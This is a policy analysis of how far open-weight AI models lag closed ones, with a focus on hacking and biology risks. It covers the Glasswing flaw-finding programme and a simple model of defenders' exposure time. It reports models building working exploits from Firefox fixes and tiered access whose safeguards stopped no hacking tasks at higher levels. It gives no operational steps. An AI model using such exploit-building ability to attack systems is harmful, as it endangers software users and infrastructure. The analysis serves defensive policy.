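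K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so estimates made on release day make open models look closer to closed models than they usually are. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and found that it was four months. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was statistically significantly better. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, it found a lag of six months in the same data.

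Epoch AI suspects that even these figures are too low. Leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78% respectively. The tests require somewhat different skills, so tuning may explain only part of the wider gap on the private test.

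Old benchmarks can also hide a gap between models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. On one set of school mathematics problems that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5%.

For a regulator, tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant than general indexes. AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has fewer such tests and a model may stall because of poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking. Epoch AI's October estimate,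 based on Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3, was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of building working attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that an average lag of six months could include almost no lag in one skill and a long lag in another.

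Open models look closest to closed ones in user ratings. CEPS cites a 3.3% gap between the top closed and top open models on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That percentage doesn't convert directly into a lag in months, and it reflects what people like in ordinary answers, which has little to do with a model's ability to break into a network.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
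|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmark index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General benchmark index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General tests of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
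| Barry | Index of hacking tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CEPS | User ratings on Arena | 2026 | A 3.3% gap, not a length of time |

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, varying by task. But on Epoch AI's general index, the lag averaged three months from 2023 to 2025 and was slightly longer in early 2026. For hacking today, six months is a reasonable round figure, give or take a couple of months.

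### The delay as a sum

Suppose defenders need D months to prepare after a closed model first gains a dangerous ability. Open models gain it L months after the closed model, and a restriction adds another F months. Attackers with an open model then have the ability before defenders are ready for:

exposed period = D − L − F

If the result is negative, the exposed period is zero. As an illustration, take D = 9, L = 6 and F = 2:

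9 − 6 − 2 = 1 month

Without the restriction, the exposed period would be three months. If defenders needed four years instead of nine months, the restriction would reduce it from 42 months to 40:

48 − 6 − 2 = 40 months

| Time defenders need | Exposed without restriction | Exposed with restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 48 months | 42 months | 40 months |

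A two-month restriction is therefore unnecessary when defenders are quick, removes most of the danger when they are a little too slow, and removes less than 5% of the period of exposure when they need years. It could still be valuable in the last case, because a month of exposure to a possible pandemic may be far worse than a month of exposure to ransomware. But a government in that position could not rely on delay alone, and would have to prevent the weights from being published at all or find a much faster defence.

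L and F also depend on the attacker. A state that steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one. Someone with only a home computer waits longer than a group that rents accelerators, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. Removing files from hosts adds almost nothing to F for an organised criminal, while chip controls might add months by slowing the next model's training.

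### Project Glasswing and the repair of software

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the main test of the delay argument in cyber security. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to find flaws in important software, rather than releasing it to the public. In June Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet.

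Anthropic said in October that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners.

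Repairs have been much slower where outsiders can count them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found in open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger held 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked fixed:

217 ÷ 37,966 ≈ 0.6%

In the eight weeks before that, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings, over 200 a day, and recorded 15 more fixes, about one every four days.

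These figures overstate the failure. Most of the findings are unconfirmed, and VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger is probably incomplete. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. A large company with paid engineers may be repairing flaws quickly while a volunteer project falls further behind.

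Still, the ledger shows a backlog in checking and repair. Somebody has to check each report before fixing anything, and many reports turn out to be worthless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. The Hacker News adds that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws. For open-source software, D is largely the time people need to check reports and repair flaws, so giving them a better model for finding flaws may add to the backlog. Paying maintainers could shorten the exposed period more than an extra two months of restriction would.

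Publishing a fix doesn't end the danger either. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code and showed where the flaws were. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker can respond by releasing updates sooner after a fix becomes visible.

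### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The Firefox result is good evidence that open models can help attackers, since it involved real software and a modest budget. It does not show how many criminals have the skill to set up such an attack. There are also early signs that attackers are using open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

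Defenders have gained too. When Zhipu (now Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

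Open models' relative weakness at building attacks has so far favoured defenders. Defenders can start repairing a flaw once they find it, but attackers must also build a working exploit. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. If open models close that gap before repairs speed up, the advantage will probably shift to attackers.

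VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck presents this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it could equally mean that owners patched the flaws in time or that attackers had easier targets. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that other researchers found would help distinguish these explanations.

Price also affects who gains. A simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. By the time an ability reaches open models, it may be cheap enough for attackers to try on many more targets, though the lower price also helps small defenders.

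### Biology

The case for a very large D comes from biology, where Amodei expects vaccines and other defences to take years even in the best case. A delay of six or eight months would cover only a small part of that time.

The counter-argument is that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of materials and laboratory skill, rather than a lack of information. Much of the relevant biology is already in textbooks and journals, but an attacker must still obtain a pathogen or build one from DNA, grow it, keep it infectious and avoid catching it. Laboratory workers learn much of this by practice, and it is often hard to tell why an experiment failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. On this view, an open model adds little danger by itself, and governments should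 concentrate on controlling materials.

That argument is strong for a model that only recites facts, but weaker for one that can suggest what to change based on a description or photograph of a failed experiment, because such a model supplies some of the missing skill. Materials would still be an obstacle, though Amodei fears that common ones may be enough. Aum Shinrikyo had no such model, so its failure is weak evidence of what a similar group could do now.

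Existing tests don't resolve this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test didn't check whether the answers were correct. AISI warns that its estimates of the lag in hacking support no conclusions about other fields. The nearest thing to an estimate for biology comes from OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights less than four months after releasing o3. One pair of models from the same company is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect a longer lag in biology than in hacking.

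### Who gets the head start

Most defenders cannot start work as soon as the closed model exists, although the calculation assumes they can. Glasswing's early partners included Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, while ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, spent weeks petitioning for access, according to CEPS. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from critical infrastructure sectors in 15 countries, CyberScoop reports. That brought the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Chinese developers have also begun to choose which defenders get access first. Zhipu initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

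A restriction helps a defender outside the group much less. Suppose a small water company can begin preparing only when an open model arrives, in month L + F. It will be ready D months later and is exposed until then. In the earlier example, the exposure lasts nine months with or without the restriction, which only delays when it begins.

The company may still benefit indirectly. If Microsoft uses its early access to repair Windows, everyone who installs the update is safer. This helps least with software a company wrote for itself and with old equipment that nobody updates.

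Developers can reduce the disadvantage by widening access in stages. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams: one for defensive work, one for authorised attacks on a client's systems, and one for a few organisations that test safety systems. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped 46 of 50 hacking tasks at the defensive level. At the next level they stopped none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The levels therefore change what users can do, but protection at the higher ones depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants. A government that prolongs the head start could require developers to admit hospitals, small utilities and foreign public agencies, which would otherwise bear the disadvantages of delay without using the extra time.

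### Measuring the delay

Government testers could replace the general estimates with a public record for each dangerous ability. It would list the dates when a closed model first showed the ability, when defenders got access, when an open-weight model matched it, and when a model that fits on one accelerator matched it. Full control of the target in the exploit-building tasks would be a good place to start, because K3 had not achieved it in July. Testers would have to keep the tests private, remove the models' refusals, and give each model the same budget.

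Once researchers have measured the lag for a dozen or so abilities, they could estimate F by comparing the lags before and after a new restriction. But the November chip rule and the new defences against distillation arrived within months of each other, so a change in the lag could come from either.

Estimating D requires different records. For software, Anthropic and its partners could publish how long it takes to fix half of the serious flaws they find, and then to get the update to half of the affected machines. Separate figures for volunteer projects and small organisations would show who is still exposed when an open model catches up. For biology, researchers could give novices harmless laboratory tasks, letting some use a model and the rest only ordinary reference material. If the model made little difference even to people with months to practise, materials and skill would be the real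 limit, and the years needed for a vaccine would be a much weaker reason to restrict models.
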